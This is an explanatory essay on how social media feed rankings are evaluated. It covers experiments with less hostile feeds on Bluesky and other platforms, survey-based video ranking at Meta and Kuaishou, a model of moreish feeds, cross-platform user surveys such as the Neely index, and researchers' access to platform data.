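Participants were also poor judges of how much toxic content there was. Ranking by engagement amplifies toxic political content, but before the election, participants with the engagement-based feed estimated its share of Bluesky's content to be 3.75 percentage points lower than those with the chronological feed did. The question was about the whole platform, but people had little to judge it by except their own feed. A survey that asked users how toxic a platform was could therefore favour the ranking that showed them more toxic posts.

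### Why people liked one redesign and not another

The Bluesky feed replaced toxic posts and posts by very active accounts with posts the person was likely to respond to. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes inserted news and politics, often from accounts the person had never followed. The researchers who tested them suggest that negative news is unpleasant, that people dislike posts that contradict their beliefs, and that the new posts displaced ones they valued. Displacement alone is a weak explanation, because Diverse Approval also replaced political posts with posts from outside accounts, and reported experience barely changed.

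The ranking that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down is the closest match to the Bluesky redesign. Its effect on reported experience was −0.016 SD, with a 95% range from about −0.05 to +0.02. That range includes a small gain, so the two experiments' findings on demoting hostility may be consistent.

The studies compared their feeds with different baselines. On Facebook, Reddit and X, the baselines were rankings that large companies had spent years refining. On Bluesky, the baseline was an engagement-based feed that the same researchers had built for the experiment. A simple ranking based on popular posts is probably easier to improve on than Facebook's. Prosocial Ranking Challenge notes that its rankings hadn't gone through the proper cycle of user testing that a company would normally do before a launch.

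The questions also differed. Bluesky participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky." Participants in the six-month experiment answered four questions from the Neely Social Media Index, an existing survey of people's experiences online. They cover whether, in the past two weeks, someone has had a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful there, experienced something that affected them negatively, or seen content they consider bad for the world.

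A good news report could lower that last score. If Add News shows a man an accurate article about a bombing, he might be glad to have read it but still say that it affected him negatively or that he had seen something bad for the world. He might also say that he learned something useful, which would raise the score. The published index combines all four answers, so the overall fall can't show whether people learned less, felt less connected or saw more that upset them.

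### Phones, dropouts and creators

The two extension experiments changed feeds only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants in the six-month experiment had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but many presumably still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones. This probably made the effects smaller than if the whole platform had changed its ranking.

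The researchers had to contact over 250,000 people to get their sample. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. People dropped out of the new rankings and the control group at similar rates, so the comparison is fair for those who remained. But it can't show how the rankings would affect people who won't tolerate an extension that slows a site by a second or two.

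The Bluesky experiment kept more of its participants. Of the 1,834 people who ever opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study. But participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. These requirements helped ensure that people saw the feed, but they also mean the experiment can't show whether people would have used it less if they had been free to leave.

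These experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so they couldn't show how creators would respond to a platform-wide change. Stray and colleagues expect such a change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. People who are less polarized also tend to share posts that are less polarizing.

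Creators could also learn to get high scores from the software without becoming more constructive. The researchers had planned to reward nuance but dropped the idea when they found that their software mostly rewarded long comments. If a platform had adopted that measure, people could have gained reach by making their insults longer. A politician could similarly gain reach by opening an attack on the other party with a touching personal story.

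Several members of the team are building GreenEarth, a system that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds like these. It could show whether people pick a less hostile feed when nobody pays them to use it. But as long as most readers stay on other feeds, creators will have little reason to change what they write.

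## Using survey answers to rank videos

The experiments around the 2024 election mostly tested rankings that researchers had designed to make feeds more constructive. A platform can instead ask users what they think of a post and rank by their answers. Researchers have simulated this with tweets, and Facebook and the Chinese app Kuaishou now do it for short videos by showing a question in the feed. Very few viewers answer, so software has to predict what everyone else would have said. The platforms already measure how long each person watches every video, so they need a good reason to add surveys and predictions.

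### Why a longer session can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a platform that only wants to make its users happy can misread their behaviour. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A kind host who judges by behaviour will refill it in both cases.

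Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. They treat its preferences as what the user really wants.

After each video, the reflective self still wants another with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Each of these is worth v̄ to the user and takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Further videos are worth nothing, but the user keeps watching until one fails to appeal to the impulsive self. If each video appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, the user watches p/(1 − p) extra videos on average. The probability p is called the "moreishness" of the feed.

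session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the session = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose each wanted video is worth 3 and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. The table compares a feed with two altered versions of it.

| Feed | q | p | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Session length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
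| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 9 videos to 14, so a platform that records only session length can't distinguish the change that destroys most of the session's value from the one that more than doubles it.

If the platform raised p to 0.92 in the original feed, a session would last 16.5 videos and leave the user worse off than not visiting. The reflective self would then stop opening the app. If the platform kept raising p and changed nothing else, engagement would climb steadily until the feed gave the user no net value, then drop to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

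Moreishness isn't always harmful, because a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose v̄ = 3 + 0.8p and q stays at 0.8. The value of a session then rises until p reaches 0.5 and falls after that, reaching zero when p is about 0.93. Sessions get longer as p rises across this whole range, so longer sessions are more valuable while p is below 0.5 and less valuable once it is above.

Return visits are more informative to the platform, because the reflective self decides on them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, but this doesn't establish session length as a good measure, because people with plenty of free time may both stay longer and return sooner. The paper also found that heavy shallow browsing was often a misleading sign of retention, while saving items was among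 the best signs. Even a perfect record of return visits wouldn't fully measure how much sessions are worth, since in the model a session worth 1 brings people back just as surely as one worth 16.

Asking viewers could help fill that gap. It could also help with bad experiences, which are hard to detect because people give much less negative feedback than positive. *USM* (2024) describes a system that uses surveys in TikTok's feed to predict and limit such experiences.

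### One question on Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described how it uses a survey to rank Reels on Facebook. Each day it asks viewers in some randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for differences between the people who answer and those who don't. It then reduces each answer to a yes or a no.

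Next, a small model learns to predict the survey answer for any viewer and any video. Many of its inputs are the main ranking model's predictions of the viewer's behaviour, so Facebook still relies heavily on engagement. The survey answers help the small model learn how that behaviour relates to interest. For instance, it might learn that watching a cooking video to the end is a weak sign of interest unless the viewer also tends to follow cooks.

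The predicted answer then becomes one more input to the ranking score. A video with a high prediction gets a modest boost, and one with a low prediction moves down. Facebook also uses the predictions before ranking, to update its profile of each person's interests and find more candidate videos that suit them.

Facebook had previously inferred interests with rules of thumb, which worked badly. In the survey, viewers said that only 48.3% of the videos these rules identified as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%. Together with the overall accuracy that Meta reports, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the survey were a match. The counts below are roughly what this means for every 1,000 videos.

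| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching videos found, out of 393 | 178 | 260 |
| Other videos wrongly identified as matches | 191 | 151 |
| Correct verdicts on all 1,000 videos | 595 | 715 |

Answering "no match" every time would have been right for about 607 of the 1,000 videos, more often than the old rules were. Meta doesn't say in its announcement how those rules combined likes, watch time and other signals, so we can't tell from the figures how well any one signal works alone. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it identifies as matches aren't.

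Meta then tested the system on more than 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention improved, though Meta didn't say by how much. The feed showed more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, though the niche videos weren't necessarily from small creators.

The better ratings show that the predictions work on live users. They are weaker evidence that people were happier with Reels in general, because Meta judged the ranking partly by the same kind of survey answers it had trained the model to predict. The change is also modest. If 39% of ratings were high before, a 5.4% increase would bring that to about 41%.

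### Asking people whether they will return

A video can match someone's interests without giving them a reason to come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore asked viewers on a large social media platform how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". They compared the answers with those to the interest question and to a third question, "Was this video worth your time?" Viewers in 18 countries gave about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question.

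The researchers then built a model to predict whether each person would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The basic version used the person's activity that day and over the previous 28 days, their response to the video, and the video's topic. The table shows the effect of adding the answer to one survey question. "Ranking accuracy" is the chance that the model scores a random person who returned higher than a random person who didn't, so guessing would get 50%.

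| Information used | Correct predictions, everyone | Ranking accuracy, everyone | Ranking accuracy, people with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 83.0% | 63.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 82.8% | 63.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 83.8% | 63.5% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It helped most for people with little other data. Among them, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment.

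The interest question added almost nothing to the prediction of who would return, yet the Reels ranking built on much the same question improved retention. These results are compatible because predicting who returns means comparing different people, and one answer about one video is weak evidence of a person's habits. The Reels test compared different rankings, and a feed of videos that match people's interests slightly better could bring them back a little more often.

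The question about returning may do well partly because it asks people to forecast the behaviour the model is trying to predict. Someone who habitually opens the app while waiting for the bus can truthfully answer "very likely" even after a dull video. The model already took past use into account, so the answers must add some information beyond habit. But they don't show whether the person will be glad to have come back. The American students who used TikTok but would have preferred that nobody on campus had it could also have answered "very likely".

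Bakhshi and colleagues then used predicted answers in the live ranking. A video got a fixed boost if its predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%. It lost points if that chance was below 38%, and the penalty grew as the chance fell. Videos in between kept their ordinary score. The researchers aimed for 60% of the predictions that triggered a demotion to be right, so about four in ten demoted videos would have pleased the viewer, leaving neutral answers aside.

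Over 14 days, this ranking increased sessions per user by 0.030%, or about one extra session in every 3,300. The margin of error runs from 0.004% to 0.056%. Complaints changed much more, with taps on "not interested" falling by 2.6% and reported content becoming 1.36% less common. The fall in complaints is probably the better sign that viewers preferred the new feed, although the researchers call the tiny gain in sessions the most critical result. They also acknowledge that two weeks is too short to show lasting value to users.

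### Quality scores that pay off late

Besides surveys, platforms use quality scores as an alternative to engagement. These scores are the same for every viewer, such as an estimate of how likely a headline is to be clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024; published version 2025) summarizes what companies had learned about both methods, based on a workshop with people from seven platforms. Many participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores. They also generally believed that ranking by quality often makes people more likely to keep using a platform in the long run.

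Facebook removed several quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. The scores that mattered most were for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, so the quality scores seemed to be reducing engagement. But after two years, the same users were less active than others. Similarly, when YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

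A likely explanation is that people keep clicking misleading headlines for a while, then gradually lose trust in the feed. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) cites a search experiment that fits this pattern. When Microsoft's Bing deliberately gave people less relevant results, they put more effort into refining their searches but came back less often over time.

Such reversals seem unusual. At a second workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues, most of the 26 experts, who came from 15 platforms and four universities, agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. They thought published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

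But the participants named changes to quality signals as one of the main exceptions. Two months may also be too short to find such exceptions, since Facebook's reversal appeared at some point between one month and two years. A company that relies on two-week tests may therefore judge most changes correctly but reject the ones that would have made its feed less trashy.

There was less public evidence for using surveys. Five of the seven platforms at the first workshop were already using predicted survey answers about individual posts, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in recommendations "far from pervasive". Several platforms said their predictions were correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by those predictions helped. Meta's two tests now provide some evidence that it does, at least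 in the short term.

### Who answers, and in what frame of mind

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kuaishou app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

The few people who answer a survey may not be typical. If half of all viewers are satisfied, and satisfied viewers are twice as likely to answer, two-thirds of the answers will be positive. Meta's researchers weight answers by characteristics such as age, region and how much people use the platform, but that doesn't help if satisfied people answer more often within each of these groups.

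The timing of the question also affects which videos get a rating. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it gets no ratings for videos that people swipe away at once. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their question at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

None of these questions is about whether the viewer wanted to be watching at all. In the feed that was harder to put down, the viewer watched nine videos after their reflective self wanted to stop. They might truthfully say that the last one matched their interests perfectly, yet still wish they had gone to bed half an hour earlier. A question about the whole session would be more likely to reveal that regret.

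Ranking changes seldom shift the answers to broader questions enough to measure. Participants in the first workshop agreed that this was true of overall satisfaction, and that effects on general wellbeing and polarization were usually below 0.05 standard deviations. News stories also shifted the answers to Meta's surveys about its reputation. A platform can therefore improve its ratings for single videos more easily than it can find out whether people are happier with the app.

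People may also answer differently when they have time to think. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight posts and respond as they normally would. The participants then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them based on how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but while scrolling they hadn't engaged with those sources any more than with unreliable ones. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many similar ones.

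The study can't show how common this gap is. The main analysis covers only 20 people, and the researchers deliberately left out four others who showed no gap. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. A person met it by engaging with a poor source and giving that kind of post no more than one coin, but someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them one coin each.

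The coins are still a useful contrast with the surveys on Reels and Kuaishou, because people divide coins when planning a feed but rate videos while watching one. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the impulsive self may influence the ratings more. Planning has its own bias, since people may choose the news they think they ought to read.

The wording of a survey also affects its results. Workshop participants said that almost everyone picks 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which is why YouTube has offered answers up to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues say that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

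### When the answers become a target

A measure often becomes less informative once people make it a target, an idea known as Goodhart's law. Sigerson and colleagues give an example. People who are active seven days after a change also tend to be active after 60 days, so a company team might use seven-day activity as a proxy for 60-day activity. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, seven-day activity will rise, but it will no longer predict 60-day activity.

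Creators can't organise fans to give good survey ratings as easily as they can organise likes, because the platform chooses whom to ask at random. But the ranking uses predicted answers, which depend partly on behaviour that creators can influence. If saves raise a video's predicted rating, for example, creators can ask viewers to save it, much as posters on X push for replies.

Many videos could score very well on predicted survey answers without pleasing viewers much. One platform at the first workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is linear, a video whose prediction is two standard deviations above average would get answers only about 0.4 standard deviations above average.

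*CHASE* (2026) simulated 20 rounds of documents adapting to a ranking. The correlation between a document's similarity to those that ranked well and its independently judged quality fell in all six subject areas, by between 0.018 for books and 0.107 for web pages, though it stayed positive. The features that the ranking favoured became less useful for identifying good documents, even though the documents didn't generally get worse. The simulation illustrates the process, but it didn't involve videos or surveys, so it doesn't show how fast this would happen on Reels.

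A platform can limit the damage by continuing to collect new survey answers and retraining its model on them. If viewers start giving poor ratings to videos the model predicted they would rate highly, the platform can at least see the problem.

Companies that use surveys still rely on retention, because they judge the surveys by it. Meta presented better retention as proof that its interest survey worked, and Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to predict return visits. Li and colleagues checked Kuaishou's survey by confirming that satisfied viewers also showed stronger engagement. This is a sensible way to make sure people aren't answering at random, but a survey whose results always matched engagement would add no new information.

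In Kuaishou's seven-day test, satisfied answers rose by 0.5% to 0.9%, and watch time rose by about 0.5%. Using Meta's interest survey to rank videos also raised both ratings and engagement. Perhaps better matches make people happier and more active, as in the feed that stayed interesting for longer. But companies may also be less likely to launch or publicise a ranking that makes people happier and shortens their sessions.

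Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows what effect such a ranking could have. Cutting p from 0.9 to 0.8 shortens the session from 14 videos to 9 and raises its value to the viewer from 1 to 6. But the platform would lose more than a third of its viewing per visit, and unless people came back often enough to make up for it, the platform would have little commercial reason to keep the change.

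## Comparing platforms by surveying their users

Meta and Kuaishou use surveys to compare one video with another inside their own apps. To compare the apps themselves, someone independent has to ask users of every app the same questions. The main attempt is the Neely Social Media Index, from the University of Southern California. USC Marshall's *Neely Center Introduces First-of-its-Kind Social Media Index* describes it as the first public survey to track people's experiences across popular platforms over time. The index shows how good or bad people's experiences are on each app, but the ranking algorithm is only one influence on those experiences.

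### Four questions about 16 services

The researchers ask American adults four questions about each service they use, from X and TikTok to email and text messaging. All four questions cover the past four weeks. The table gives the best and worst results up to January 2025 from Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, except for the low figure for learning, which comes from the 2023 summary in the Neely Center's *Social Media Index*.

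| On this service, have you... | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| witnessed or experienced something that affected you negatively? | Pinterest | X, then Facebook |
| seen content you consider bad for the world? | Discord, then Pinterest and FaceTime | X (33% said yes), then Facebook (25%) |
| learned something useful or important? | YouTube (50.9%) and Reddit, tied | Snapchat (3.5% in 2023) |
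| had a meaningful connection with others? | WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging, tied at over half | Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, X and YouTube, tied |

YouTube and Reddit are the best places to learn something and among the worst for connecting with anyone. Pinterest causes the fewest bad experiences. It also ranks near the bottom for connection, but that doesn't make it a failure, because people mostly use it to collect pictures and few use it to talk to each other. X does worst on both negative questions, but the share of its users who had learned something useful rose by about nine percentage points in two years, perhaps because the last survey coincided with the 2024 election.

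Naming the best platform overall requires deciding how much learning something useful should count relative to connecting with friends. Stray and colleagues combined the survey answers into one index when they tested new feed rankings, but any such index also requires deciding how much each answer counts.

The order of the platforms is fairly stable. X has had the highest rate of negative experiences in every wave since the first. In a Polish survey in Designing Tomorrow's *USC Marshall Neely Ethics & Technology Indices*, X and Facebook also ranked worst for negative experiences, and YouTube ranked best for learning. Because the questions are about users' recent experiences, the answers should depend less on a company's reputation than the answers to Meta's surveys did. However, somebody who dislikes X's owner may still be quicker to call a post there bad for the world.

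The sample is also much better than an online poll's. It comes from the Understanding America Study, a panel of about 15,000 US residents recruited by random sampling. The first wave surveyed 1,965 people in the spring of 2023, and five more waves followed by January 2025. But even a good national sample contains few users of the smaller platforms. About 15.5% of adults use Reddit, so a sample of 1,965 would include about 305 Reddit users, and a result of 50% among them would have a margin of error of almost 6 points. The sample would include only about 28 Bluesky users, too few to draw useful conclusions about Bluesky.

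### Teenagers on three apps

The Neely results are for adults. *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) compares what 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 said about the three apps in a Pew Research Center survey in the autumn of 2025.

| Share of the app's teenage users who say... | TikTok | Instagram | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| it hurts their sleep | 37% | 24% | 26% |
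| they spend too much time on it | 28% | 19% | 19% |
| it hurts their mental health | 9% | 11% | 9% |
| it helps their friendships | 24% | 36% | 44% |
| someone has insulted them, threatened them or spread rumours about them there | 18% | 19% | 27% |

Snapchat does best for friendships and worst for harassment, and frequent messaging may explain both. On Snapchat, 57% of teenage users message people every day, compared with 34% on Instagram and 24% on TikTok. Friends keep in touch through messages, and bullies can use them too. No ranking algorithm chooses what a classmate sends you, so neither result is good evidence about Snapchat's feed.

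A general question alone would not have shown these differences between the three apps. About seven in ten users of each called their experience mostly positive, and 3% called it mostly negative.

TikTok seems to disrupt sleep more than the other apps do, since a separate survey found almost the same gap. *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 482 teenagers from the panel that the Neely index uses. Among TikTok users, 42.8% blamed the app for disrupted sleep, compared with 28.3% of Instagram users and 0.6% of email users.

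It is less clear that TikTok's ranking keeps teenagers awake. In the Pew survey, 82% of TikTok users gave entertainment as a major reason for using the app, compared with 55% of Snapchat users. Bored teenagers in bed at midnight are therefore more likely to open TikTok than Snapchat, and some would stay awake watching YouTube if TikTok didn't exist.

### Different people, doing different things

Hours of use affect the scores directly. The Neely questions ask whether something happened at least once in four weeks, so people who use an app more have more chances to say yes. Suppose every hour on either of two apps carries a 1% chance of a bad experience:

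chance of at least one = 1 − 0.99^hours

Someone who spends 14 hours on the first app has a 13% chance of reporting a bad experience, compared with 25% for someone who spends 28 hours on the second. The second app looks almost twice as bad, even though an hour on it is no worse than an hour on the first. This matters most for TikTok, because S&P Global's *Social media in the US is still driven by a generational divide* (2025) found that it was the only platform on which most users spent at least an hour a day.

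The same research found that Gen Z adults spend over five hours a day on social media, about three times as much as Gen Xers and baby boomers. An app with a young audience would therefore tend to get worse scores even if people of each age had the same experience on it as on rival apps. If 30% of people under 30 and 10% of older people had bad experiences on any app, the overall rate would be 24% for an app with 70% of its users under 30 and 14% for an app with 20%.

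Researchers can correct for age by weighting the answers so that both apps have the same mix of ages. It is harder to correct for what people want from an app. *Reflecting on 1,000 Social Media Journeys* (Solomonik, Ruiz and Heuer, 2026) found that different generations adopted platforms to meet different needs. Pew Research Center's *X users' experiences with news* (2024) found that most X users say news is at least a minor reason they use it, but most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok don't. The news is often bad, so people who look for it will see more that upsets them.

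Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, had the highest rate of bad personal experiences in the first Neely survey, at 26.1%. Motyl explains in *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* (2024) that many of the written complaints were about crimes near users' homes. A resident who learns of a burglary in the next street has had a bad experience but may also be glad to know about it. Over the following year the rate fell by 37%. Nextdoor may have caused some of that drop, but the rate would also have fallen if there were fewer burglaries.

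A person's feed also depends on who else posts on the app. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two large election surveys to estimate the politics of the people who post on X. When voters were weighted by how often they posted, Democrats led by about 45 percentage points in 2020, but Republicans had a small majority by 2024. X's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024. A Democrat who opened X that year would therefore probably have seen more posts from Republicans than in 2020, and might have called more posts bad for the world, even if the ranking had not changed.

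### When unhappy users leave

Suppose 100 people use an app, and 40 of them report bad experiences. Then 20 of those 40 leave. At the next survey, 20 of the remaining 80 users report bad experiences, so the rate has fallen from 40% to 25%. The company could announce that it had cut bad experiences by more than a third, even though the feed hadn't changed.

If 20 of the 60 contented users had left instead, perhaps for a newer app, the rate would have risen to 50%.

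X's feed could have become worse without the survey results showing it, because dissatisfied users may have left. Between March 2023 and January 2025, X lost more than a quarter of its monthly users among American adults, while the share who saw content they considered bad for the world went from 31% to 33%, a change within the margin of error. If 31 of 100 users reported such content at the start, and 26 users then left, including 16 of those 31, an unchanged feed would leave only 15 of the remaining 74 reporting it, or 20%. For the share to reach 33%, about nine of the others would have to start reporting it. Newcomers also joined, and the published totals don't show who left, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

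Some of Twitter's unhappiest users may have left before the first survey. MediaWell's *social media stampedes* describes users' discontent with looser moderation and a ranking that favoured paid content after Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022. People moved to other platforms gradually, but the first Neely survey didn't begin until March 2023.

The Neely researchers question the same panel each time, so they can compare the answers of people who stayed. In the first example, 20 of the 80 people who stayed complained before and 20 complained afterwards, so this comparison correctly shows no change. But the comparison works only if bad experiences always happen to the same people.

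Suppose instead that bad experiences happen at random, so that everyone has a 40% chance of one each month. The people who leave are those who have just had a bad month. Among those who stay, only 25% complained that month. The next month 40% of them complain, because their chance of a bad experience is still 40%, so the feed seems to have got much worse.

Real experiences fall between these extremes. Motyl's 2024 report gives a correlation of about 0.35 between people's answers in different surveys. With that correlation and an unchanged feed, someone who complained in the first survey would have a 61% chance of complaining again, and everyone else would have a 26% chance. Among the people who stayed, (20 × 0.61 + 60 × 0.26) / 80, or about 35%, would complain in the second survey.

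| Who has bad experiences, with the feed unchanged | Everyone using the app | People who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same people | 40% → 25% | 25% → 25% |
| People chosen at random each month | 40% → 40% | 25% → 40% |
| Something in between (correlation 0.35) | 40% → 35% | 25% → 35% |

Both comparisons in the last row are wrong, in opposite directions. Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging several earlier answers from each person, so that one unlucky month counts for less. The Neely researchers are in a good position to do this because they have six surveys.

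Surveying the same people repeatedly accounts for whatever stays constant about them, such as a gloomy temperament, but not for what happens to them between surveys. Panel members described a school shooting in Nashville in one survey and the war in Gaza in another, and no platform caused either event. Repeated surveys also can't show what the people who left would have experienced if they had stayed.

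Some panel members also don't answer. In the Understanding America Study, between 70% and 80% of active members answer a typical survey, according to its *UAS Brochure* (2024). Those who do answer may learn that saying yes brings more questions, and start saying no. Motyl thinks this is highly unlikely to explain the fall in complaints up to early 2024, partly because complaints fell mainly on a few platforms. That is a good reason, since people tired of follow-up questions should have said no about every platform.

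A panel could be more useful for comparing two apps than for following one. *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (Axios, 2025) reports a Pew survey in which 84% of American adults used YouTube and 71% used Facebook, so at least 55% used both. If researchers compared only those people's answers about the two apps, differences in age and temperament would cancel out. But someone who uses YouTube to learn plumbing and Facebook to argue with relatives would still rate them differently, regardless of how each app ranks its posts.

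### One algorithm on four networks

In a simulation, researchers can give every platform the same users. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, using software agents that post, share and like messages according to fixed rules. The four "platforms" are simplified networks named after real ones. On the simulated TikTok, every agent's posts can reach every other agent. On Twitter they reach followers, on Facebook they travel through friends, pages and groups, and on Reddit they stay inside communities.

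Each network had about 10,000 agents and ran for 10,000 steps. At each step, one random agent had a 45% chance of posting a message. If it didn't post, it might look through its feed of up to ten messages and reshare one that met its personal standard of quality. Each message had a quality score from −1 to +1 for how informative it was. The researchers ran every network ten times with the newest messages first and ten times with the most reshared first.

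| Simulated network | Average quality of what agents saw: newest first | Most reshared first | Share of messages that anyone saw: newest first | Most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 0.41 | 0.48 | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Twitter | 0.42 | 0.48 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| TikTok | 0.38 | 0.03 | 16.9% | 0.2% |

Ranking by reshares made the feed slightly better on Facebook and Twitter but much worse on TikTok. On Facebook and Twitter, a message has to get past several agents with standards before it can become popular, so popularity is a sign of quality. On TikTok, the earliest messages appear in everyone's feed at once, collect reshares and crowd out nearly all later ones. Early messages can be good or bad, so the average quality ranged from −0.24 to +0.44 across the ten runs.

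If this is right, you can't say which of the two algorithms is better without naming the network. Two apps with the same algorithm and identical users could also get very different survey scores.

The result for Facebook has some real-world support, since people who switched to a chronological feed in 2020 saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The result for TikTok is less believable because the real TikTok chooses videos to suit each viewer and includes some with few likes, which should keep a handful of early hits from permanently filling every feed.

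Saeed and colleagues also conclude that the algorithm has no effect on a platform like Reddit, but this result seems to come from the simulation's set-up. Their Reddit had only 2,000 links between 10,000 users and 100 communities, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no community. There were about nine posts per community, and a feed with room for ten hardly needs ranking. Each agent also acted only about once on average, too few times to form a habit or leave in disgust. The simulation gives good reason to think that a network's structure can change an algorithm's effects, but its figures aren't estimates for the four companies.

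### What outsiders can observe

Researchers outside the companies can also look at feeds directly. Each method removes some of the differences between platforms and leaves others.

| Method | What researchers get | What still confuses a comparison of two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Donated data | What real users saw or watched | Different users, purposes, hours and posts to choose from |
| Browser extensions | The posts on the screen in order, with ratings if users give them | The same differences, and phones are missing |
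| Test accounts | The feeds that two apps give to the same scripted behaviour | Different posts to choose from and different formats |
| Public data from the company | Posts and their public counters | Who saw each post |
| Internal data from the company | Potentially, viewing logs and experiments | Different users and posts, because each company tests only its own app |

In data donation, which NORC's *social media research* describes, users share their own social media data with researchers. This accurately shows what those volunteers saw but usually leaves out the posts that the software evaluated but did not show. The same gap makes simple counts of posts in feeds hard to interpret. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, looked at the top four posts in users' feeds on five platforms and found that only 18% came from people the users knew. As in the Meta trial, that could reflect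 either the ranking or a shortage of friends' posts.

Browser extensions allow a better comparison, because the same person can rate ranked and chronological posts from one app, as participants in the 2023 Twitter study did. Suppose people want 60% of the ranked posts and 50% of the chronological ones on one app, and 70% and 68% on another. The second app has the better feed, but ranking improves the feed more on the first. Asking people which app they prefer would not reveal this difference. The result still depends on what the chronological feed contains, because an algorithm has more room to improve the feeds of people who follow dull accounts.

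Test accounts avoid the problem of different users by replacing them with scripts, which don't quit in disgust or vary in mood. But scripts can't measure whether people enjoy a feed. The same behaviour may also signal different things on apps with different formats.

The companies' own data has become harder to get. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers had used widely, in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to make companies share some of this data. Its strictest rules cover platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. These platforms must give researchers access to data and offer users at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. The European Commission added Reddit to the list of these platforms in August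 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS on the law's separate routes to public and non-public data. For public data, researchers apply to each company, and the companies disagree about what counts as public. For non-public data, a national regulator, usually Ireland's, examines each application closely, and regulators had approved none by mid-September 2026.

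Researchers must apply separately for each platform, so comparing TikTok with Instagram requires two approvals. Even then, they may study only "systemic risks" to the EU. These include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, so a study of lost sleep might qualify, but a study of whether one feed is duller than another probably wouldn't.

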